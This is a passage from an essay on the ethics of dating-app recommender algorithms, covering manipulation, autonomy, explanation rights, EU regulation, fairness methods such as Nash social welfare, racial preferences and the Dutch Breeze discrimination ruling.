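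The two accounts of manipulation differ most clearly on the daily limit. Tinder tells free users that they have run out of likes and offers to sell them more. Because Tinder does this openly, it isn't manipulation on the first account. On Klenk's account it may be, if the limit exists to make users impatient. Yet people often welcome limits. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let participants set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to and kept them until the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. A dating app could let users choose their own limit, which would be hard to object to on any of these accounts.

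### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown discusses two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires one endorses, in Frankfurt's sense. The other is self-understanding. Brown argues that recommenders undermine volitional alignment by design, because they learn from clicks and viewing time, but that they can help with self-understanding.

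Brown writes mainly about social media and imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. When his feed fills with posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, Hao concludes that he behaves like a member of that community and begins to explore a side of himself that had faded. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic".

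Brown considers the philosopher Casey Doyle's objection that people who let an algorithm tell them what they think or want stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that this applies only to people who accept the algorithm's output without thinking. Hao and House treated the recommendations as a question and answered it themselves.

A more serious problem is that users can misread a feed. Brown's second character, Farah, considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must behave like a conservative and pulls away from her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. On a dating app, Daichi might see a run of divorced women and conclude that the app has detected his type, when it showed him those women because they log in more often.

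Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users what "users like you" means and give them more control. The two aims can conflict, since House might never have found the playlist if she had chosen everything herself. Brown suggests showing users how the system has grouped them and asking whether they want more of the same.

House's story shows that a feed can help someone discover a want, but not how often this happens or how often people draw the wrong conclusion. On Christman's account, she would be autonomous whether she discovered the want or acquired it, as long as she was content with how it developed.

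### The comparison with friends and family

Bonicalzi and colleagues describe three ways recommenders may reduce autonomy. They can manipulate or deceive people. They can reshape someone's identity by repeatedly treating them as one type of person, so that Daichi starts to think of himself as a man who dates hikers. And they can narrow what people know, which leaves them with fewer reasons to reconsider.

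Friends, families and cities do all of this too. A friend introduces Daichi to women the friend thinks would suit him. His parents may praise some girlfriends and say little about others. If he had grown up in a fishing town instead of Tokyo, he would probably want somebody different. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that nobody's self has ever been free of outside influence, and say that autonomy doesn't require this. A critic of dating apps therefore has to explain how the apps' influence is different.

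An app can push millions of people in the same direction, while a friend influences only a few. Scale makes an influence harder to escape and its mistakes more harmful, but it doesn't by itself make the influence manipulative. For example, a public service that showed everyone in Japan the same profiles under a published rule would have enormous influence and might make people's tastes more alike, but it wouldn't be manipulating anyone.

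Personal targeting isn't enough either. Daichi's sister knows him better than any app does and chooses her advice to suit him, which is why he asks her. Targeting becomes worrying when someone uses it to find out when he is least able to think.

Secrecy matters more. Daichi knows that his friend can introduce him only to people the friend has met, and he can ask why the friend thought of Rina. *Algorithmic Colonization of Love* points out that Tinder users decide whom to swipe on, but only from profiles the algorithm has already selected. Daichi may not realise how many people the list leaves out.

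The influencer's interest also matters. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* suggests that some dating apps may tacitly depend on users not finding a permanent relationship. Suppose Daichi's friend Kenji secretly received a small payment for every month that Daichi stayed single. Kenji's introductions would be suspect even if he had only one friend and used no algorithm. If Kenji had told him about the payment, Daichi could have taken it into account or found another matchmaker.

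Secrecy combined with a conflicting interest seems to be the strongest reason to treat an app differently from a good friend. Bonicalzi and colleagues come close to this view, since they are most concerned about systems that exploit common mental weaknesses to steer people towards what benefits somebody else.

The comparison doesn't excuse apps that influence users the way bad friends or overbearing parents do. People have long put up with some influences they had good reason to resent. Some of Ji's interviewees described family pressure that was open, but even open pressure can be so strong that a daughter can hardly form a view of her own.

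### A right to an explanation

If secrecy is part of the problem, one remedy is to make companies explain themselves. *Dating Apps and the Right to an Explanation* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues for a legal right to this in countries where apps have become the main way of meeting partners and promise to help people find love. Companies would have to answer at least two questions:

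- Does the app's design gratuitously prolong users' search for a relationship?
- What honest changes could a user make to their profile to improve their chances of finding a partner on the app?

The first question directly addresses the conflict of interest. The word "gratuitously" matters because some delays, like those in the algorithm that Rios and colleagues tested, produce more matches. But a company could truthfully answer no if it had merely neglected good matches. Regulators would learn more by asking what the system maximises and comparing its results with those of a system that maximised relationships.

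To answer the second question, a company could alter one part of a profile and see how its model's predictions change. It might tell Daichi that women would like him back 6% of the time instead of 4% if his first photo showed his face clearly. This would be useful, though popular advice would help less as more people followed it. Such advice could also influence what kind of person he tries to be, especially if he learned that women preferred men with a hobby he doesn't enjoy.

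The article also considers the objection that such a right would cost companies and society too much. The cost would depend on how much detail the law required. General answers about a whole app would be fairly cheap, while reliable personal advice for millions of users would not.

Neither question covers whether the app changes what its users want. The list is explicitly open to additions, so a third question could be, "After a year on this app, how do people's choices differ from those of similar people who saw random profiles?" Companies can't answer this yet, but a duty to answer it would give them a reason to run the necessary trials.

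There may also be technical limits on what a company can explain. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want for automated decisions is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from the systems. A company can report that a shorter distance would have moved Rina up Daichi's list, but it may have no intelligible answer if he asks why the system treats them as a good pair.

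### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, already requires some disclosure. A platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also list any options users have to change these parameters, but it doesn't have to offer any.

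The Act's definition of an online platform covers apps such as Tinder, Hinge and Bumble, where anyone eligible can sign up and see other members' profiles. The Act exempts small firms, roughly those with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million. An exclusive app whose staff approve each applicant may fall outside the definition.

The strictest rules apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. Through 2025, the Commission had not designated any dedicated dating app, but it had designated Facebook, so the rules may cover Facebook Dating if it counts as part of the same service.

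*A Right to Constructive Optimization* criticises the Act's approach and proposes a right to recommenders that support people's self-determination and self-development. But this proposal also concerns very large platforms, so it would not cover most dating apps, even though they may influence a more important part of their users' lives.

Two other EU laws apply to apps of any size. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A false match score that wasted a user's evening would probably not fall under this ban, though it might break EU consumer law on misleading practices.

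The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused phone contract, that this information must include an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It is still uncertain whether leaving Rina off Daichi's list would have a significant enough effect to qualify.

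Even the right to a copy of one's data has been hard to enforce. In November 2026 the Irish regulator fined Tinder's operator €11 million because its "Download My Data" tool left out some information or only summarised it, without making this clear to users. The inquiry had begun in January 2020 (European Data Protection Board, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*, 2026). A deputy commissioner said that such tools needn't supply everything but must be open about what they supply (quoted in Smalley, *Match fined $10 million for alleged Tinder privacy violations*, 2026). Tinder is contesting the decision (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). The case concerned copies of data, so it gives users no right to learn why the app showed them a particular person.

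### Constructive Alignment

Disclosure rules make an influence visible to users but don't limit it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid helping to form people's preferences, so alignment should aim to govern that influence. They propose five constraints on how a system may change its user while trying to improve the user's well-being.

The model treats preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values. It tracks beliefs separately from preferences, so it can distinguish effects on beliefs from effects on tastes, which the DR-MDP combined. It also separates the system's actions, such as choosing which profiles to show, from the interaction around them, such as whether the photo comes first.

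| Constraint | What the system must do | What a dating app might measure (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between layers of preference low | Whether a user's swipes favour different people from his stated long-term goals |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid a course that the user later regrets | Whether he would rather have seen different lists |
| Bounded influence | Keep his preferences close to a baseline | Whether he chooses differently from a comparison group on the same test profiles |
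| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making his factual beliefs less accurate | Whether his guesses about replies get worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep his options open when his preferences are unclear | How many kinds of people he can still easily reach |

Epistemic integrity is the easiest to quantify. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happens, counting a reply as 1 and no reply as 0. Suppose Rina has a 20% chance of replying and Daichi guesses 30%, which gives him an expected score of 0.17. If a false label raises his guess to 60%, his expected score worsens to 0.32, so the label violates epistemic integrity.

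In the model, bounded influence limits the gap between the user's expected preferences under the recommender and those under a baseline. One cap, *δ_max*, applies to the gap at each step, and another, *B*, applies to the sum of the gaps. Suppose the app measures how much more often Daichi likes test profiles with professional photos than those without. Without the app's influence, the figure would stay at 10 percentage points. With it, the figure is 12, 14, 16 and 18 in the first four months, so the gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20. If *B* is 25 and *δ_max* is 5, the total is within its limit, but the gap exceeds *δ_max* in the third and fourth months.

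Kanwal and Tran describe *δ_max* as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline, so a steady rise of 2 points a month eventually exceeds it. The sum has a similar problem. If Daichi's taste stopped changing after the fourth month, the gap of 8 would still count every month, and the total would pass 25 in the fifth. Any lasting change would eventually use up the budget, even one he had asked for. A limit on how much the gap grows each month would fit their stated aim better.

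The constraints also need to work together, because Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the user's preferences at the end of the period, which the recommender may have shaped. Bounded influence limits how far a company could exploit this, but only if the caps and the baseline are sensible. Kanwal and Tran leave both open, along with how to measure most of the other quantities. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects addiction or discrimination. Their framework identifies the choices a company has to make and defend, but a dating app couldn't implement it yet.

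### Where the autonomy standard runs out

Kanwal and Tran say that systems that structure interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Even alphabetical order would favour people whose names start with A. An autonomy standard therefore can't require an app to leave its users' wants untouched. It can rule out methods such as false scores, but many lists would pass, and the company would need some other standard to choose among them.

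Disclosing an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it either. Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings, and none removed the bias. A company could publish how it uses repeated faces and still get the extra likes. The first account of manipulation would then stop applying, because the influence would no longer be hidden, but Daichi's choices might shift just as much.

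Explanations can also mislead. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that trying to make them user-friendly may produce a satisfying story that doesn't match what the system did. *Maximal Transparency for Online Recommender Systems* (2026) defines what complete openness would involve and says it is almost certainly not desirable. On a dating app, a full account of why Daichi saw Rina today might reveal that eleven other men had skipped her.

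Finally, people can freely form wants that are bad for them. A woman may know why she keeps falling for married men, accept how she came to want them, and be miserable every time. An app can respect her autonomy by not tampering with the want, but it doesn't have to find her more married men. Other wants mainly harm somebody else. A man might come to want, without any influence from an app, a much younger partner who depends on him for money and is afraid to leave.

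## The claims of the people being recommended

The woman that man is looking for may be on the same app, which has to decide whether to show her to him. Revealed preference, reflective endorsement and autonomy all concern the user who receives the list, so none of them accounts for her interests.

The problem also arises with decent partners. Each time an app shows Rina to Daichi, it gives her a chance that another woman doesn't get. Even if every man on the app wanted Mio, approved of wanting her and had come to want her without manipulation, the app couldn't satisfy them all, and each man's list would still affect other people's chances. Being shown can also bring a woman messages she doesn't want, so it isn't always a benefit.

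### Three men and three women

Suppose an app shows each of six people one profile a day. Two people match only if the app shows them to each other and both say yes. The invented figures below give his chance of liking her, followed by her chance of liking him:

| | Mio | Rina | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daichi | 80%, 60% | 60%, 30% | 30%, 10% |
| Ren | 90%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| Sho | 40%, 10% | 50%, 40% | 5%, 40% |

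If the app shows everyone their favourite, Daichi and Ren both see Mio, Sho sees Rina, and no man sees Aya. Mio sees Daichi, Rina sees Ren, and Aya sees Sho. Only Daichi and Mio see each other, so the expected number of matches is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

The app could instead sort the six into pairs and show the members of each pair to each other. There are six ways to do this, and the table includes the two best:

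| What the app shows | Chance of a match | Expected matches | Product of the three chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's favourite | Daichi and Mio 48%, nobody else | 0.48 | 0 |
| Pairs with the highest total | Daichi and Mio 48%, Ren and Rina 40%, Sho and Aya 2% | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Pairs with the highest product | Daichi and Mio 48%, Ren and Aya 15%, Sho and Rina 20% | 0.83 | 0.014 |

Both sets of pairs are better than the favourites, and neither lowers anyone's chance of a match. Ren no longer sees Mio, but she wasn't going to see him anyway. The choice between the two sets is harder. The second gives Sho and Aya a realistic chance, but compared with the first, it cuts Ren's chance from 40% to 15% and Rina's from 40% to 20%.

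### Trading matches against envy

Nash social welfare is the product of everyone's expected benefits. Maximising it helps people with poor prospects, because doubling a 2% chance raises the product as much as doubling a 40% chance. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2025) uses it to make recommendations fairer to both sides.

In their model, everyone receives a ranked list and pays less attention to profiles further down. One man envies another if he would expect more matches if he took the other man's places on women's lists and his own list stayed the same. Their simplest example has two men and one woman. Both men are certain to like her if they see her. She is certain to like the first man if she looks at his profile. Suppose she has a 90% chance of liking the second if she looks at his. She always looks at the top profile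 but looks at the next only half the time.

To maximise matches, the app always puts the first man on top. He then has a 100% chance of a match and the second man has a 45% chance, so a slight difference in how much she likes them leaves the second man with less than half the first man's chance. If the app chose the order at random each time, the chances would be 75% and 67.5%. Total expected matches would fall only from 1.45 to 1.425, and neither man would envy the other.

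Tomita and Yokoyama's method starts with the men's lists fixed and adjusts the women's lists to raise the product of the men's expected matches. It then fixes the women's lists, adjusts the men's in the same way, and repeats. They tested it on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, using past responses to estimate who would like whom and then simulating the matches:

| Rule for making lists | Expected matches | Cases of envy |
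|---|---|---|
| Each user's favourites first | 60.1 | 4,511 |
| Highest chance of mutual liking first | 106.0 | 1,373 |
| Best one-to-one pairing, repeated for each place on the list | 96.8 | 246 |
| Most matches in total | 111.4 | 765 |
| Nash social welfare | 90.4 | 45 |

A case of envy is one user envying another of the same sex, and 79,600 such cases were possible. Serving everyone's own favourites led to the fewest matches and the most envy. The Nash method almost eliminated envy but produced 19% fewer matches than the rule that maximised them. The repeated pairing is a reasonable compromise, with 13% fewer matches than that rule and about a third as much envy.

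The exact method is slow, taking more than 1,000 seconds in tests with 50 to 75 people on each side. Tomita and Yokoyama developed a faster approximation, with a setting for how much weight a platform gives fairness. However, for every setting they tried on the Japanese data, either the exact Nash method or repeated pairing did better on both matches and envy. On data from speed-dating events with about 550 participants, the fast Nash method reduced cases of envy from 1,754 under repeated pairing to 35, but expected matches fell from 180 to 132.

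Treating users fairly loses fewer matches when they want different partners. In simulations with 75 users on one side and 50 on the other, the Nash method lost less than 1% of matches when tastes were unrelated and 12% when general popularity made up 80% of each person's preferences. A recommender that makes its users' choices more alike, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, could therefore also increase the number of matches lost by treating them fairly.

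Even when nobody envies anyone, some people can get more matches than others. A man whom few women like might get few matches even if he had a popular man's places on women's lists, so he may envy nobody. On the Japanese data, the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of expected matches and 1 when one person has them all, was still 0.38 for one sex and 0.48 for the other under the Nash method. The simulations assume that more matches are always better and that nobody's preferences change.

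Tomita (2026) warns in *MODE* that spreading attention can also go too far, leading a platform to recommend unsuitable people to some users for the sake of others. The paper's method looks for a set of recommendation lists in which no user could expect more matches from a different list if everyone else's stayed the same. It produced more expected matches than the other methods in tests on artificial data and on data from a large dating platform.

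In that model, only one side receives lists, and the other side responds to the people who have liked them. Suppose each of the three men receives a list with one name on it. Each woman always looks at the like she prefers most, and looks at the next one half the time. Ren does best if he sees Rina, who prefers him to Sho. Sho also does best if he sees Rina, because he has a 12% chance with her even when Ren is competing, compared with 2% with Aya. Expected matches rise to 1.00, but once again no man sees Aya.

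The rule protects the men who receive lists, but not Aya, whom the app left out. Tomita argues that users' own lists matter most to their satisfaction because users can see those lists, but Aya loses just as much even if she never learns that she was left out.

### Whether to redesign racial preferences

These methods take people's chances of liking each other as given. Those chances may partly reflect race, and some researchers think platforms should try to address this. *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft et al., 2018) reviews popular American dating and hookup apps and argues that redesigning them could change who meets whom without taking decisions away from users. According to Lefkowitz (2018), the researchers want apps to offer users ways to describe themselves other than race and ethnicity, post messages promoting inclusion, and avoid algorithms that discriminate. They also criticise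 racial filters, and Hutson said, "Serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out." South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* adds that they think algorithms could give race less weight and help users branch out from their usual choices.

The argument for redesign is that no layout is neutral. Ma and Gajos, for example, found less racial bias when the photo came last. If the order of a page changes how people choose, there is no special reason to treat their choices on today's apps as their real preferences. Desire also develops in a culture that ranks people by race, and an app that presents race as something to select for may reinforce that ranking. The harm falls on the people others filter out, who had no say in the design.

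Redesigning a dating app doesn't have to mean forcing people to date anyone they don't want to. One example in Hutson (2019), *What dating apps are doing to fight bias*, is a profile badge that lets users show they are open to dating someone of any HIV status. Hutson argues that such changes make apps more inclusive without limiting people's choices.

Critics reply that romantic choices are too personal for platforms to influence. Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* describes a study that acknowledges this objection but argues that desires don't exist independently of a platform's design or the surrounding culture.

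That response doesn't fully answer the objection. People can be entitled to act on a want even if it has social causes, and nobody owes anyone else attraction. If being able to change a want were enough to justify correcting it, a company that disapproved of same-sex relationships could use the same argument to steer gay users towards the opposite sex, which would be wrong even if it worked.

People may also have reasons other than prejudice for using a racial filter. A Black woman may use one to find men who share her experiences, or to avoid men who would insult or fetishise her. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (2021) simulates the filtering and messaging changes that Hutson and colleagues suggested, and acknowledges that removing filters can make it harder for people to find the partners they want. Widening one user's taste also uses other people's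 time. To get Daichi interested in a group of women he usually skips, an app would have to keep showing those women to him, even though he will probably turn them down.

Both sides are partly right. The experiments described earlier show that design changes people's choices, but they provide much less evidence that a dating app's recommendations change whom people find attractive. The case for redesign is therefore strongest where it doesn't depend on changing what people want.

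### Declining to amplify a preference

A platform can refuse to amplify a racial preference without trying to change it. Suppose a woman likes 24% of the men she sees from her own ethnic group and 20% of other men, and the app has equal numbers of each. If the app ranks men by these averages, it will fill her list with men from her own group. This turns a slight preference into complete separation, much as Coffee Meets Bagel did for users who had stated no preference. If the app showed her equal numbers from both groups, she would like 22% of the men on her list, only two fewer per hundred than if they were all from her own group.

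The even list works whether or not her like rates change. A programme to broaden her taste succeeds only if they do, so it gives the company an incentive to influence her taste. Some users might want such help, and the company could offer it, but only with their consent.

The even list might broaden her taste as a side effect, but the one-sided list might narrow it, so leaving the ranking alone doesn't avoid the risk of changing what she wants. Removing a racial filter is a harder case. It isn't meant to change what she wants, and she can still skip any profile, but it overrides something she explicitly asked for, whereas the even list overrides only the app's inference.

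### The Breeze ruling

In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze asked a human rights body whether it could correct its algorithm for ethnic bias. The app has roughly 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day. It has no chat function. When two people like each other, they pay and choose a time and place for a date. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that Breeze's users depend heavily on its algorithm, whereas people on many other apps can keep rejecting suggestions until they find someone they like.

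Some users of the dating app Breeze complained in a survey that their suggestions weren't ethnically diverse enough. The company checked and found that the app was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Its algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to photos, but it learned from likes, and Breeze believed that its mostly light-skinned users tended to prefer people of their own ethnicity. In Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, the company's data analyst Thomas Crul says they suspected the algorithm was reinforcing human prejudices.

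Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings on discrimination are advisory, whether it could adapt its algorithm to promote diversity. It also asked how far beyond compensating for discrimination it could go in raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match.

The Institute reasoned that users are free to have ethnic preferences when they choose a date, but that Breeze may not amplify them. The algorithm didn't discriminate directly, because it didn't use ethnicity. But showing dark-skinned users less often was indirect discrimination, which Dutch law permits only with an objective justification. Breeze hadn't offered one, so the Institute ruled that Breeze was not just allowed but required to prevent this. It also ruled that a correction wouldn't count as positive discrimination, because it would make dark-skinned users' position more equal without privileging them.

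In its ruling, the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicions without a statistical test and didn't decide whether the discrimination had been illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have been able to justify it. Finding people dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably serves it. The difficult question would be whether another algorithm could do the same job with less harm to dark-skinned users.

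The Institute also didn't specify how to measure amplification. Suppose viewers like 25% of light-skinned users' profiles and 20% of dark-skinned users' profiles. For every 100 times the app shows the average light-skinned user, it could show the average dark-skinned user:

- 100 times, which would satisfy a standard called demographic parity
- 80 times, in proportion to how often viewers like each group
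- 50 times, because the algorithm favours popular users

The last of these clearly amplifies users' preferences. Showing dark-skinned users 80 times only reproduces those preferences, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say it is unclear whether the ruling allows this. They think showing people in proportion to their popularity is a poor fit for dating, because it implies that some ethnic groups have more merit than others.

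Demographic parity has problems too. If members of one group tend to find partners quickly and leave, the app will show that group less often even though nobody has harmed them. The app could compare only users who are equally active, but some people may have become less active because it rarely showed them to anyone.

Privacy law makes any of these standards hard to check. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity. Breeze could ask users for explicit consent, but those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to correct bias, but dating apps aren't on its list of high-risk systems.

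De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze could instead reduce popularity bias for everybody, which requires no data on ethnicity. This would remove the part of the gap caused by the algorithm's bias toward popular users, like the one Çeldir measured on a Korean platform, but not the part caused by users' own choices. Tomita and Yokoyama's method would probably have a similar effect, since it stops small differences in how much people are liked from becoming large differences in how many matches they get.

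The Institute has since applied discrimination law to other digital systems. A month after the Breeze ruling, it decided that a university hadn't discriminated against a dark-skinned student who said its exam software had failed to recognise her face properly. In 2025 it ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly against women in how it displayed job advertisements on Facebook. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), which the Institute commissioned, examines whether quantitative methods can measure and prevent discrimination by algorithms.

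### What users are owed

Discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds, such as ethnicity and sex. A recent political theory of dating apps is about what the apps owe all their users. In this theory, the apps belong to a "digital sexual sphere", the online part of the area of life in which people look for sex and intimate relationships.

Societies rely on couples and families for much of their care work, so they need some way for people to start relationships. A few companies now control much of that process. According to the theory, they must use this power in line with their users' interests. Users' agreement to the terms isn't enough to justify that power, because the largest apps are hard to leave and their competitors tend to copy them.

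Under the theory, people have three claims. The first is to noninterference, which rules out threats, unwanted sexual pictures and other harm or disrespect. The second is to equal standing, which people lack when others regard them as unfit to be anyone's partner. The third is to choice improvement: others should help people find opportunities for the kind of relationship they want, if this isn't unreasonably burdensome. None of these gives anyone a right to sex or a date. Daichi has no duty to consider Aya as a partner, but the app's design shouldn't make it harder for anyone to consider her.

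By these criteria, apps already provide some of what people are owed. Requiring a match before a message protects users from unwanted contact. Private conversations let gay people in hostile communities look for partners without their neighbours finding out. But racial filters can undermine equal standing, and so can rankings that learn from other users' rejections. Bans for misconduct protect some users but harm others, because people sometimes file false reports against those who turned them down. A wrongly banned user may lose their main way to meet partners, so the theory implies that apps should offer fair appeals as well as effective reporting. It also supports regulation and clearer explanations of how the algorithms work.

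The claims count against leaving Aya unseen, but they don't settle which pairs the app should choose, because Ren has a claim to choice improvement too. One way to apply the theory is to guarantee everyone a minimum chance of a match and then maximise total matches. With a 10% minimum, the app would have to pair Ren with Aya and Sho with Rina. With a 2% minimum, it would pair Ren with Rina and leave Aya with Sho, who would almost certainly skip her.
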